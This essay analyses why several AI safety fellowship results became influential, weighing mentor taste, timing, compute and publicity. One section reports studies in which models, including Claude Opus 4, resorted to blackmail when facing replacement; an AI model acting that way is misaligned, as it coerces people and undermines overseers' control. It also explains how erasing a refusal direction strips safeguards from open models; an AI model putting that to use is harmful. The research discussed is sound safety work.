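Nanda didn't expect the paper to matter much. Nanda thought it was already widely accepted that models represent most concepts as single directions, so one more example didn't seem like a major discovery. The paper became Nanda's most cited work from MATS, with more than 400 citations, and Nanda has since written, "I was wrong!" Nanda also misjudged who would use the method. People could already remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so Nanda assumed that anyone who wanted to remove them would fine-tune. But the new method was easier and cheaper, and many people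 adopted it.

One wrong forecast in more than 30 papers is weak evidence about a mentor's average judgement. But the hypothesis is supposed to explain the outstanding successes, and the mentor did not foresee how well the stream's most successful paper would do.

Nina Panickssery, the SPAR mentor whom Arditi and colleagues credit with the original proposal, came closest to picking the question in advance. This somewhat supports the idea that mentors choose well, but Panickssery had been a MATS fellow in the same period and was not yet an established mentor.

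The hypothesis therefore fits activation addition and out-of-context reasoning well, the reversal curse poorly, and the refusal result only in part. It fits better if the mentor only had to choose the general subject, which a mentor did in all four cases. But research on a subject as broad as refusal can produce many unimportant results, and the original circuit study might have produced one.

The two results from 2025 probably began with mentors' proposals, as is usual at Anthropic. Evans and Sam Marks of Anthropic supervised the work on subliminal learning, which continued Evans's long interest in what models pick up from training data beyond its literal content. This doesn't mean that either mentor expected a love of owls to pass between models through lists of numbers.

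### People who moved between projects

Panickssery worked on contrastive activation addition in Turner's MATS stream and mentored Arditi and Obeso in SPAR around the same time. By the time the refusal paper came out, Panickssery was at Anthropic. Arditi went from SPAR to Nanda's stream at MATS and then to the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Alex Cloud commented on a draft of the activation addition paper before joining Turner's stream in the summer of 2024. Cloud became Turner's co-mentor in the next cohort, then moved to Anthropic and was lead author of the subliminal learning paper. As a co-mentor, Cloud worked closely with a fellow on a project about distillation, so some of the interest behind subliminal learning may have come from Cloud rather than from Evans or Marks.

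Other fellows have become mentors. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's, went on to Google DeepMind and then Anthropic, and now has a MATS stream (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*).

These careers support the view that mentors matter, but they suggest that mentors help by teaching techniques rather than by picking good problems. Turner's method for computing a vector passed to Panickssery, then to Arditi, then to the persona vectors project, and at each step someone who knew the method well worked directly with someone learning it. A mentor can teach a working technique without knowing which use of it will prove important. Arditi's fallback was possible partly because the technique was already available.

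The careers also make the five results weaker evidence of good taste than five separate successes would be, because each result made some of the others more likely. Activation addition, the refusal direction and persona vectors share a method and are connected through the people who worked on them, and Evans worked on three of the five results. The two groups are also connected, because Arditi and Evans both worked on persona vectors and Cloud moved from Turner's stream to subliminal learning.

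If appearing repeatedly is a sign of taste, Arditi should get credit for it as well as the mentors. Arditi is an author of two of the five results and did the work under three mentors: Panickssery, Nanda and Jack Lindsey. Arditi's work remained influential when the mentors changed. One career can't settle the question, particularly since the refusal paper must have helped Arditi get the Anthropic fellowship, but this record fits a fellow's taste at least as well as a mentor's.

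### Other explanations for the same record

Well-known mentors attract strong applicants, so their fellows might have succeeded under almost anyone. Nanda's selection process makes this especially likely, because the eight or so people who reach the final phase have each chosen a problem and made progress on it twice. Some of his fellows had written several good papers in the field before they arrived. But five of the eight fellows in the summer 2025 cohort had little experience with interpretability, and by halfway through the program some of them had helped explain emergent misalignment. They may have been very able, but they were not yet experts and probably needed help finding a good problem.

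The number of projects a mentor supervises also matters. Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows. If every project had a 3% chance of becoming a standard reference, whoever supervised it, a mentor with 30 projects would have a 60% chance of at least one such success, while a mentor with three would have a 9% chance. The busier mentor would look far more perceptive even if both chose problems equally well. Nanda's list of notable papers, which includes work on hallucination and on the flaws of sparse autoencoders, is impressive, but it was selected from a much longer list. The same is true of the papers that Turner and Cloud present as their track record.

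A famous mentor also attracts readers. Evans had already worked on TruthfulQA, which both Arditi's team and Turner's team used to evaluate their methods. Researchers who knew that work were more likely to notice his next paper. Citations therefore depend on a mentor's reputation as well as the importance of the question, so a mentor whose early success was partly luck could still look like a good judge of problems later.

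In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda attributed an unusually productive start in research mostly to luck, and partly to being good at taking opportunities. Interpretability was tiny when Nanda joined it. Nanda said that people in a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. There were also many unanswered questions, so a mentor needed less taste to find a good one.

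These explanations are compatible, and good taste could have made a mentor famous. But the list of successes would look much the same under any of them.

### What data would tell them apart?

A simple model shows what is missing. Suppose the importance *y* of a project's result is the sum of four parts:

*y* = *m* + *f* + *p* + *e*

Here *m* is what the mentor adds through supervision, *f* is the fellow's ability, *p* is the quality of the problem and *e* is luck. The hypothesis about taste is that *p* is higher for certain mentors. If one mentor's projects average 8 and another's average 5, the difference could come from *m*, *f* or *p*, and with few projects it could also come from *e*.

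Fellows who change mentors help to separate the mentor's contribution from the fellow's. If fellows who did well with their first mentor do equally well with their second, their success was probably due to the fellows themselves, but if they do much worse, it was probably due to the first mentor. Finding out whether a mentor contributed through supervision or through the choice of problem would also require comparing projects the mentor proposed with projects that fellows brought to the same mentor.

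MATS could make a fairer comparison using its admissions data. In every cohort, some people must narrowly miss a place with one mentor and work with another instead. They should be about as able as the people who narrowly got in. In the summer 2025 cohort, for example, five people who took part in Nanda's online phase but didn't reach the final phase found other MATS mentors.

Five people are far too few to detect a difference between groups of mentors. If one group produced standard references 6% of the time and another 3%, a study would need about 750 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS made about 120 offers for its entire summer 2026 cohort. A study would therefore need a finer measure than success or failure, such as having researchers rate each result without knowing who wrote it.

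*MATS fellow selection* (2026) compares MATS applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. The applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Everyone in the comparison had already passed a demanding selection, and the differences between them were small, so these figures don't show that ability matters little.

The ratings are also a poor measure of taste. A single factor, roughly whether the mentor thought well of the fellow overall, explained 60 to 70% of the variation across the separate scores. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's coding will probably rate the fellow's judgement highly too. The ratings also can't be used to judge whether the mentor chose a good problem, because the mentor gives them.

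The MATS application includes a test of research taste, which could be more informative. If fellows' scores on it predicted the importance of their later results as accurately as who their mentor was, much of the taste behind the successes would have come from the fellows.

The most direct test would be to have mentors and outside researchers rate every proposal before work began, including those that nobody took up. A few years later, other researchers would rate the results without seeing the authors' names. The rejected proposals matter because other teams sometimes pursue the same ideas, and their results would show what a mentor had missed. Nanda already advises junior researchers to write down predictions about their projects and check them afterwards. If mentors had done the same since 2022, their records would show how typical Nanda's low expectations for the refusal paper were.

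## How much did timing, open models, tools and compute matter?

A mentor can only choose a problem that someone has the means to study. All five results relied on models that other organisations had built, some only months old. Even the two Anthropic projects ran their main experiments on models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. If a new model or tool made a question easy to answer, any competent team that started promptly might have answered it.

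### What had recently become available?

| Result | Published | Recent openings | Possible a year earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | August 2023 | TransformerLens (2022), Llama 1 (February 2023) | Yes, on GPT-2-XL (November 2019) |
| Out-of-context reasoning and the reversal curse | September 2023 | Llama 1 (February 2023), GPT-4 (March 2023) | Mostly, on GPT-3, which customers could fine-tune from 2021 |
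| Refusal direction | June 2024 | Llama 2 (July 2023), Qwen (from August 2023), Yi chat models (November 2023), Gemma (February 2024), Llama 3 (April 2024) | No, not on any of the 13 models |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | Emergent misalignment (February 2025), GPT-4.1 models (April 2025) | In part, on older models |
| Persona vectors | July 2025 | Llama 3.1 (July 2024), Qwen2.5 (September 2024), emergent misalignment (February 2025) | Mostly, on Llama 3 |

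The refusal result depended most on timing. In June 2023, a year before the paper appeared, none of its 13 models existed. A few other open chat models did, such as Vicuna, a Llama model that academics had fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna had picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals, so a team could perhaps have found a refusal direction in it, but could not have shown that the method works on models from four companies.

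The testing tools were also new. Arditi and colleagues took many of their harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both published in 2024. They judged the answers with Llama Guard 2, which Meta had released two months before the paper.

The refusal direction seems to exist before safety training. The team ran four base models on harmful and harmless requests, and only the harmful ones produced activations that lined up with the direction taken from the matching chat model. But base models don't refuse requests, so nobody could have learned from them alone that erasing this direction stops a chat model from refusing.

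Activation addition is at the other extreme. GPT-2-XL had been available for more than three years, and the method needs no training. TransformerLens, a software library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, lets researchers read and change a model's activations with a few lines of code. Turner and colleagues used it and found most of their example pairs of prompts within minutes. Researchers could already edit activations without the library, though, so it mainly saved time. They had mainly lacked the idea, or the belief that something so crude would work.

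The main test of the reversal curse could also have come earlier. GPT-4 wrote the invented names and descriptions, but people could have written them, since there were only 90 facts. Only the test on real celebrities depended on GPT-4.

Subliminal learning did not depend on the GPT-4.1 models either. Tang and colleagues later found the effect in Pythia, which dates from 2023, and the version with handwritten digits needs only a tiny network. The experiment with a misaligned teacher had to wait until Jan Betley's team reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. That finding also gave researchers a new reason to ask how training changes a model's character, which is the question behind much of the work on persona vectors.

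The release dates of open models can explain why the refusal result came in 2024 rather than 2022, but not why fellows were the ones to find it, since anyone could download Llama 2 or Gemma.

### Who else was close?

If a second team later publishes the same finding without having relied on the fellowship's work, the gap between the two publication dates shows roughly how much sooner the fellowship made the result known.

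For the reversal curse, the gap was at most the few days between the papers by Evans's team and by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. The month before, in August 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic had published a study based on influence functions. According to Berglund and colleagues, the study showed that examples with A before B had far more influence than examples in the reverse order, and that the same held for translation.

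The three studies compensated for each other's weaknesses. Berglund's team used fine-tuning and invented facts, which might not reflect ordinary training. Grosse's team studied pretraining, but relied on approximations and on models that outsiders could not examine. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch, but on synthetic data. An earlier hint came in 2022, when Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a way to edit single facts in a model and found that an edit in one direction did not carry over to the other.

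Steering has a similar history. Turner's team described its first results with GPT-2-XL in a forum post in May 2023, and Kenneth Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention in June. A broader set of steering methods, representation engineering, followed in October. Without the fellowship, researchers would still have had a working method about a month later, though a narrower one than Turner's.

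No other group is known to have matched the refusal result, but several had done related work. By early 2024, two had compared harmful and harmless requests to find how models represent harm, and a third had added steering vectors to get past refusals. A fourth had reduced refusals by switching off selected neurons, with unclear effects on the model's other abilities. None had shown that erasing one direction is enough to get past refusals in many models. Given how much work was under way, someone would probably have shown this within a year.

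Nobody else seems to have been close to discovering subliminal learning. Distillation had been a standard technique for about ten years, but apparently nobody had reported this effect in language models. Of the five results, subliminal learning is the one that a fellowship most likely brought forward by a long time.

These gaps can understate or overstate the real delay. If a rival paper contains the same finding in a form that few people can check or use, as with Grosse's private models, the real delay would have been longer than the gap. But teams that learn they are too late often publish nothing, so there were probably more rivals than the published papers show.

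### A study that the fellows dropped

In May 2025, Anthropic fellows under Jack Lindsey were studying what changes inside a model when it becomes emergently misaligned. They stopped when they learned that OpenAI had done similar work, and later posted what they had as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). LessWrong lists the post under Runjin Chen, and Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page credits the released data to Andy Arditi. Chen and Arditi are the two fellows who produced persona vectors.

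The fellows trained sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and calculated the difference in mean activations between the fine-tuned and original versions on the same questions. They picked the 200 features closest to this difference vector and tested each by adding it to the original model.

Some of these features corresponded to fictional villains, sarcasm or psychological manipulation. Setting ten of them to zero at a single layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. The features also grew stronger, though by less, in a model trained on good medical advice, which surprised the fellows. When a reader asked whether the results came from a single training run, the fellows repeated the training with three random seeds. Of the top 200 features, 145 appeared all three times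 in Llama and 158 did in Qwen.

OpenAI's study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an autoencoder for GPT-4o with 2.1 million features, 16 times as many as the fellows' autoencoder, and 200 times as much training text. Training compute grows with both numbers, so OpenAI's autoencoder needed roughly 16 × 200 = 3,200 times as much, before accounting for GPT-4o's greater size. Both teams still found features linked to sarcasm and to prompts that ask the model to play an evil character, so the fellows saw the main effect using far less compute.

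The episode suggests that the fellowship did little to speed up the general idea that persona features drive emergent misalignment, since OpenAI would have published it anyway. The fellowship may have done more for preventative steering and for screening training data, which OpenAI's study did not include in the same form. The fellows also lost little by dropping the duplicate work, because the persona vectors paper came out only about two months later.

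### What did the experiments cost?

Both 2023 papers by Evans's team relied on donations. The non-profit Center for AI Safety provided hardware, OpenAI gave credits for its models, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work.

The credits probably covered most of the best-known experiment. The data set had 3,600 short examples. If each had about 30 tokens and the model went through them ten times, one training run used

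3,600 × 30 × 10 = 1,080,000 tokens

At OpenAI's price at the time, $0.03 per thousand tokens for the largest GPT-3, that comes to about $32. Most of the team's GPT-3 runs used smaller, cheaper models.

The hardware mattered more for Llama. Running a model takes about 2 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, but fine-tuning all its weights with the usual optimizer takes about 16. Fully fine-tuning Llama-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, therefore takes about 112 GB, while the largest GPUs in common use held 80 GB. The team did this and also ran experiments on the 13- and 30-billion-parameter versions, so it needed several large GPUs at once.

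The same arithmetic explains the hardware used in the refusal work. A model with 14 billion parameters takes about 28 GB to run and fits on one 48 GB card. A model with 72 billion takes about 144 GB, and the team used four of these cards for its larger models. Finding a refusal direction took about five minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters and an hour for the larger ones. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing for the permanent edit to a 70-billion-parameter model would cost under $5.

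Most of these experiments ran on a cluster of eight GPUs. The team thanks Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zürich, for computing resources. Two authors, Oscar Obeso and Daniel Paleka, were also there, so the machines may have come through them rather than through either fellowship.

Activation addition was cheaper still. Turner and colleagues list a single GPU with 24 GB of memory, and GPT-2-XL needs about 3 GB.

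For subliminal learning, a rough estimate is possible from the size of the model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a student with 7 billion parameters goes ten times through 10,000 lists of 50 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in all:

6 × 7 billion × 5 million = 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations

A modern GPU running at 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 35 minutes. The fine-tuning runs for persona vectors used models of about the same size. Screening training data could take longer, about 39 hours for a million conversations at the speed Kowal and colleagues measured for projection difference.

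Anthropic now gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for compute, or $60,000 over a four-month term. If a GPU costs $2.50 an hour, the monthly budget pays for 6,000 hours, enough to keep eight GPUs running day and night or to complete about 10,000 of the 35-minute runs. The fellows of early 2025 may have had a different budget, but they would have needed far less than this for the headline experiments.

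A project costs far more than its main experiment, because researchers also pay for failed attempts, control runs and searches for good settings. But compute limited these projects only slightly. The clearest example of a limit is the reversal curse project, where the team fine-tuned existing models instead of pretraining new ones "for cost reasons", which left the most natural objection to its experiment for others to answer.

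Access to model internals often limited this research more than money did. Arditi's team could not have erased a direction in a closed model such as GPT-4, and the subliminal learning team could not have looked inside GPT-4.1, whatever their budgets.

### When fellows build the tool

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps by which a model arrives at its next word, but released no code that outsiders could run. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote an open-source tool for applying the method, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced it on 29 May.

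The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on a given prompt. It starts by replacing each MLP step of the model with a transcoder, a second network trained to give the same output using only a few active features at a time. Whatever the transcoder gets wrong goes into the graph as an "error node". The method then holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so that the input to each feature becomes a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* as

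*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is how active the first feature is, and *w*(*s* → *t*) is how strongly it feeds into the second.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1 and the error nodes contribute 0.5, "Texas" accounts for more than half of the total of 3.5. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researcher can test it by switching "Texas" off and checking whether the model stops answering Austin.

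Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* why few people had done this kind of work before. Many libraries could train transcoders, but only one could find circuits, and researchers had used open tools only on models of up to 2 billion parameters. The fellows' library handles models with 14 billion. It saves memory by keeping part of each transcoder on disk until needed, and with small models it runs on Google's free Colab service. By default it uses TransformerLens, an earlier tool, and its first Gemma graphs used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained.

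People who don't write code can make graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal features. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported almost 5,000 graphs there about two weeks after the release. By early August, the total had passed 7,000, according to a joint review by five organisations on Neuronpedia. The rate had dropped from more than 300 graphs a day to about 40, which suggests that many early users were just curious. These counts exclude graphs that people made by running the library on their own machines.

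Researchers have since used it in more sustained work. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen traced Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and each graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two. The vision-language study adapted the fellows' approach to a Gemma 3 model that handles images. People still have to work out what the features in a graph mean, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce this work by grouping related features automatically.

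Other developers have extended the tool itself. A copy of *circuit-tracer* published by an outside developer lists support for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model and for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The library also accepts transcoders trained by researchers at Meta. A separate library, *CLT-Forge* (2026), trains transcoders that span several layers.

Here too, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, independently released its own library for attribution graphs at about the same time, and the company Goodfire built one for internal use. Anthropic's fellows had the advantage of working with people who had developed the method. But once the method was public, outsiders could reproduce it within months, so the fellows' main contribution was probably making it easy to use.

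The joint review, which Hanna, Piotrowski and their mentors helped write, describes the method's limits. A graph shows how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, while the graphs show only a table of separate cases. In many graphs, the error nodes are so prominent that researchers can't follow the important steps. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, because the method holds attention fixed. OpenMOSS, another research group, has since added a way to trace attention, which Neuronpedia now offers alongside the original tool.

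## Why did these results spread so widely?

Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic reported the reversal failure a month before Berglund, Tong and colleagues did, but the fellows' paper is better known. It gave the failure a memorable name, "the reversal curse", and an example, Tom Cruise's mother, that anyone could try on a chatbot.

Subliminal learning and persona vectors may be widely known for reasons other than Anthropic's name. A result can also spread because its demonstration is striking, because other people can easily run the method, or because it prompts further papers. These causes are hard to separate from the effect of a company's publicity, since a company is more likely to publicise a result that is already striking.

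### How far did each result travel?

| Result | AI company as host | Where it appeared | Signs of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | None | Forum post (May 2023), preprint (August 2023) | 439 points on LessWrong; taught in a course on training models |
| Reversal curse | None | Preprint (September 2023), ICLR 2024 | Other teams were still testing and repairing it in 2026 |
| Refusal direction | None | Forum post (April 2024), NeurIPS 2024 | Over 400 citations; about 5,000 altered models online |
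| Subliminal learning | Anthropic | Preprint and company blog (July 2025), *Nature* (April 2026) | 348 points on LessWrong; coverage in popular science magazines |
| Persona vectors | Anthropic | Preprint (July 2025), company website (August 2025) | Trade press coverage; a follow-on study of 53 traits |

Total citations favour older papers, so a yearly rate is fairer. The refusal paper had more than 400 citations by Neel Nanda's count, an average of at least 160 a year between June 2024 and December 2026. In March 2026, it ranked 15th on a list of the most influential papers from NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference accepted about 4,500 papers, according to Paper Digest's *NeurIPS 2024 Papers & Highlights* (2024), so the refusal paper was in the top 0.4%. No AI company hosted the project.

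Votes on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears, allow a rougher comparison. The first post on steering GPT-2-XL has 439 points and 98 comments, according to the forum's topic page, *Activation Engineering*. The post by Cloud and colleagues on subliminal learning has 348 points and 40 comments. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) received 257 points. The subliminal learning project, which Anthropic hosted, therefore ranks between two projects that had no company backing.

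These scores mostly reflect the interests of people who already follow AI safety and are a poor guide to academic success. Nina Panickssery's early post on steering sycophancy has only 69 points, but a later paper by Panickssery and colleagues on contrastive activation addition won an award at ACL.

### What did Anthropic's name add?

Persona vectors are better evidence that the host affects how widely results spread. Anthropic described the work on its main website on 1 August 2025. The post opened with two incidents that many readers probably knew about. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had declared its love for users and threatened blackmail under the name "Sydney", and xAI's Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Even readers who had never heard of activations could see why a company might want to measure a model's character. The post mentioned the fellows only in one sentence of the acknowledgements,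 which credited them with leading the research.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, presented the work as a new study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. A newsletter article, *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, credited Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, two universities and two safety organisations. Two junior researchers publishing alone would probably have struggled to get this much attention, especially since the basic method was already known.

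The case of subliminal learning is less clear. Anthropic announced it on its Alignment Science Blog, which is written for researchers, rather than on its main website. The announcement by Cloud and colleagues lists eight authors and their affiliations. Apart from the two fellows, only Samuel Marks was at Anthropic. Three, including Owain Evans, worked at Truthful AI, and the other two came from Warsaw University of Technology and the Alignment Research Center.

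Some readers thought of "Subliminal Learning" as Anthropic's paper. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a popular blog about AI, called it a "new alignment paper from Anthropic" on the day it appeared. But he recommended it for its picture of an owl-loving model passing lists of numbers to a student model, and gave Cloud and colleagues a prize for "best illustrative figure so far this year".

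The outside authors also had their own audience. In *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), a post on the academic language blog Language Log, the writer called the paper the most interesting recent research on language models they had seen and directed readers to it or to Evans's explanation on X. Brodsky interviewed Cloud for *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, in IBM's newsletter, and credited the study to Anthropic, UC Berkeley and Truthful AI. Scientific American had also covered the work by the time it was published in *Nature*.

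By April 2026, several organisations were promoting the paper. The journal issued a press release, which Nature Asia carried with a link to a commentary called "Bad influence". Warsaw University of Technology publicised its own co-author in *Another article by Dr Sztyber Betley in Nature*. Anthropic described the paper on X as research "we co-authored" and quoted Evans's announcement.

Live Science interviewed Oskar Hollinsworth, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He compared the effect to a class in underwater basket weaving whose professor drinks and gambles outside class. The professor talks only about baskets, yet some students become addicted to alcohol and gambling. An analogy like this lets people retell the finding without knowing what distillation is. It did not come from Anthropic's publicity, although the company's name may have made the journalist more interested in the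 story.

Subliminal learning would probably have become well known among researchers even without Anthropic, though it might have reached fewer people outside the field. Emergent misalignment was a similarly surprising result about how training changes a model's character, and Evans was its senior author too. No AI company hosted the work, but it was also published in *Nature*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all did follow-up research. MATS features it near the top of its research page and names co-author Daniel Tan as a fellow.

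Comparing the five results with one another can't show how much a well-known host helps, because all five are famous. Suppose a result becomes famous when its score reaches 10, and a well-known host adds 3 points. A project with such a host then needs only 7 points from its own merits instead of 10. If one project with a well-known host and one without both just reach 10, they will look equally successful, even though the first would have fallen short without its host. Detecting the effect would require including projects that didn't become famous.

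### Projects from the same program that fewer people noticed

Anthropic's name alone is not enough to make a result famous. The company reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. Its examples include subliminal learning, the circuit-tracing tools, TASTE, SLEIGHT-bench, Petri and model spec midtraining. The last four are much less familiar outside the field than subliminal learning, although Anthropic hosted all of this work.

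This comparison has a weakness, because Anthropic doesn't promote every project equally. Persona vectors got an article on the main website, and most projects presumably get less. Anthropic may choose to promote the results it expects to interest the public. If so, the publicity and the appeal of the results both contribute, and we can't tell from the projects it passed over how much each one matters.

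Less noticed work can still be useful to other researchers. Model spec midtraining is a method for training a model to follow a consistent character. In November 2026, a MATS project tested whether later training could undo such a character, and found that models with one still learned to answer harmful requests or cheat on coding tasks. Such a follow-up is a good sign that specialists take a method seriously, though few other people will hear about either paper.

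An earlier fellow's project may have had more practical effect than persona vectors. It produced a method for blocking a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this work a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it introduced for models that could help people build dangerous weapons, though outsiders can't easily check how much the safeguards depend on it. If Anthropic is right, the work affects a widely used product, which the public evidence doesn't show for persona vectors.

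### The blackmail experiment

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), another project that Anthropic credits to its fellows, drew wide attention. It placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's plans. The authors' affiliations include Anthropic, University College London, MATS and the research institute Mila, so this is another result that more than one program could claim.

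The story had attracted a lot of media attention before the study came out. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* recounts that Anthropic's safety report on its Claude 4 models had already described a test in which Claude Opus 4 read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. The later study showed that models from other companies also did this.

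The host probably contributed more here than for either of the 2025 results. Outsiders could have run much of the experiment by paying for access to the models, but journalists have a better story when a company announces that its own new product tried to blackmail someone than when a university team finds the same thing. Anthropic's official report also gave the fellows' study an audience that was already curious.

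On LessWrong, the post *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) received 83 points, less than a quarter of the score for subliminal learning. Many of the forum's readers probably already knew about the blackmail test and found the new results less surprising. A demonstration can therefore impress the general public more than specialists, and these two projects would rank differently by news articles than by forum votes.

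The scenario's fame is a poor guide to how often models blackmail people. The researchers deliberately set up the conflict to find dangerous behaviour before it caused real harm, but it is easy to repeat "AI tried to blackmail an engineer" without mentioning that.

### Methods that other people could use

The refusal result spread partly because people wanted to use it. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have "abliterated" in their names, after a technique adapted from the paper. Three have more than 100,000 downloads each. Many are probably copies of the same model in different sizes or file formats, so the number of separate projects must be smaller. That is still much more public use than most research papers get.

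These results could spread widely because people outside the original team wrote software libraries and tutorials. The method also takes so little compute that a hobbyist could try it on one graphics card. They could see at once whether it had worked, because the model either refused or complied.

Nanda thinks the application captured people's imagination because it was easy to achieve with interpretability methods and hard to fake. For a time, people often named the refusal paper when Nanda asked what had drawn them into this kind of research. Nanda also says it inspired at least some research at all the leading AI companies. As the paper's supervisor, Nanda has an interest in its success, but had expected little from it, which makes the testimony more believable.

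Anthropic's fellows released code for persona vectors too. Their GitHub repository had 437 stars (user bookmarks) about ten months after they created it. This is a modest number, but it may understate use of the method, because researchers who already have software for recording activations can write the central step themselves in a few lines.

By May 2026, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* was describing the vectors as "now routinely utilized" to inspect and steer models. People who study a technique may overestimate how common it is, and the description doesn't show that companies use the vectors on their products. But the method is also being taught. The RLHF Book, a textbook on training models with human feedback, has an accompanying lecture, *An Introduction to Character Training*, that covers persona vectors and the assistant axis and cites Turner's team for the idea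 of steering activations. Students who learn steering this way may use it without reading the company's announcement.

Uptake of a general idea is harder to trace to one paper. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, used a method from activation steering research to identify the neurons responsible for concepts such as "cat". The method searches for individual neurons instead of subtracting the activations for two prompts, as Turner's technique does. The paper shows that companies are interested in steering, but it shouldn't be counted as a use of Turner's technique.

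### Why subliminal learning produced so many further papers

Subliminal learning spread among researchers because the experiment was cheap to repeat and the original paper left the cause largely unexplained. Few people have a practical reason to make a model love owls, but other teams could propose an explanation and test it within weeks. For example, Zur and colleagues posted their theory about entangled tokens on 6 August 2025, fifteen days after the original announcement.

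Much of this work came from groups with no apparent connection to Anthropic. Feng's team was at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), from a research group in Göttingen, studied why the effect occurs and when it fails. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, posted in November 2025, reported that normal-looking text could pass a positive view of Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between models from different families. Anthropic's announcement may have helped these researchers hear about the effect, but they had their own reasons to spend months studying it.

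The later posts attracted much less attention than the original. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* has 58 points on LessWrong, and *Was it owl a dream*, which describes a one-night search for the effect's mechanism, has 17. Most readers were evidently more interested in the surprising result than in its explanation.

Some of the later work on persona vectors has closer ties to the original team. Jack Lindsey was the last author of both the persona vectors paper and *The Assistant Axis*, which came out six months later. Follow-up papers from the same mentor and program are weaker evidence that the wider field has found the research valuable. The study of 53 traits by Zeng and colleagues and the research on pretraining are better evidence.

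### Popularity and accuracy

A claim can keep spreading in a form that later turns out to be wrong, because publicity reaches more people than corrections do. In a 2025 interview with Brodsky, Cloud said that subliminal learning "only occurs" when both models come from the same base model, and that developers therefore had to worry about it in only a limited number of settings. The *Nature* version and later experiments loosened this condition, but Anthropic's page inviting applications to its fellowship still gave the original version in autumn 2026.

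Readers also give famous papers credit for other people's ideas. Nanda often meets people who believe the refusal paper introduced steering vectors, although Turner's team and others had published on them a year earlier. The paper seems to get credit for the technique because it demonstrated it successfully.

Citation counts also include papers that criticize the original. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, disputes the refusal paper's claim. Papers like this add to the original's influence while narrowing its conclusion. The 400 citations are good evidence that the refusal paper gave other researchers something to work on, but much weaker evidence that its title is literally true.

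### What happened after the programs ended?

Most of the publications in the table took longer than a fellowship's main phase. MATS surveyed fellows from its winter 2023–24 cohort who had stayed on for an extension, which ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Almost all had wanted to continue because their research was only starting to progress quickly after the ten-week program and was far from producing publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that others could judge.

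About 75% of the extension fellows published their results in some form, including forum posts and code. MATS reports the share with a peer-reviewed paper in two ways, which work out to roughly 43% and 57%. Only 18 of the 36 fellows answered the follow-up survey about five months after the program, so the true figures could be quite different.

The extra time was not the only reason for these publications. MATS had chosen 36 of 50 extension applicants partly for the quality of their research plans, and fellows with promising projects would have published more often even without the extra time. Extensions have since become longer and slightly easier to get, and MATS has accepted roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts.

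The refusal project came from the same winter cohort. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* appeared on 27 April, almost four weeks into the extension period, as a preview of a forthcoming paper. The NeurIPS deadline was 22 May. The full paper was online by 18 June, and Arditi and colleagues presented the work at a workshop that summer before it appeared in the main conference in December. The main idea was evidently ready by the end of the ten-week program or soon after, but the tests on 13 models became public only during the extension.

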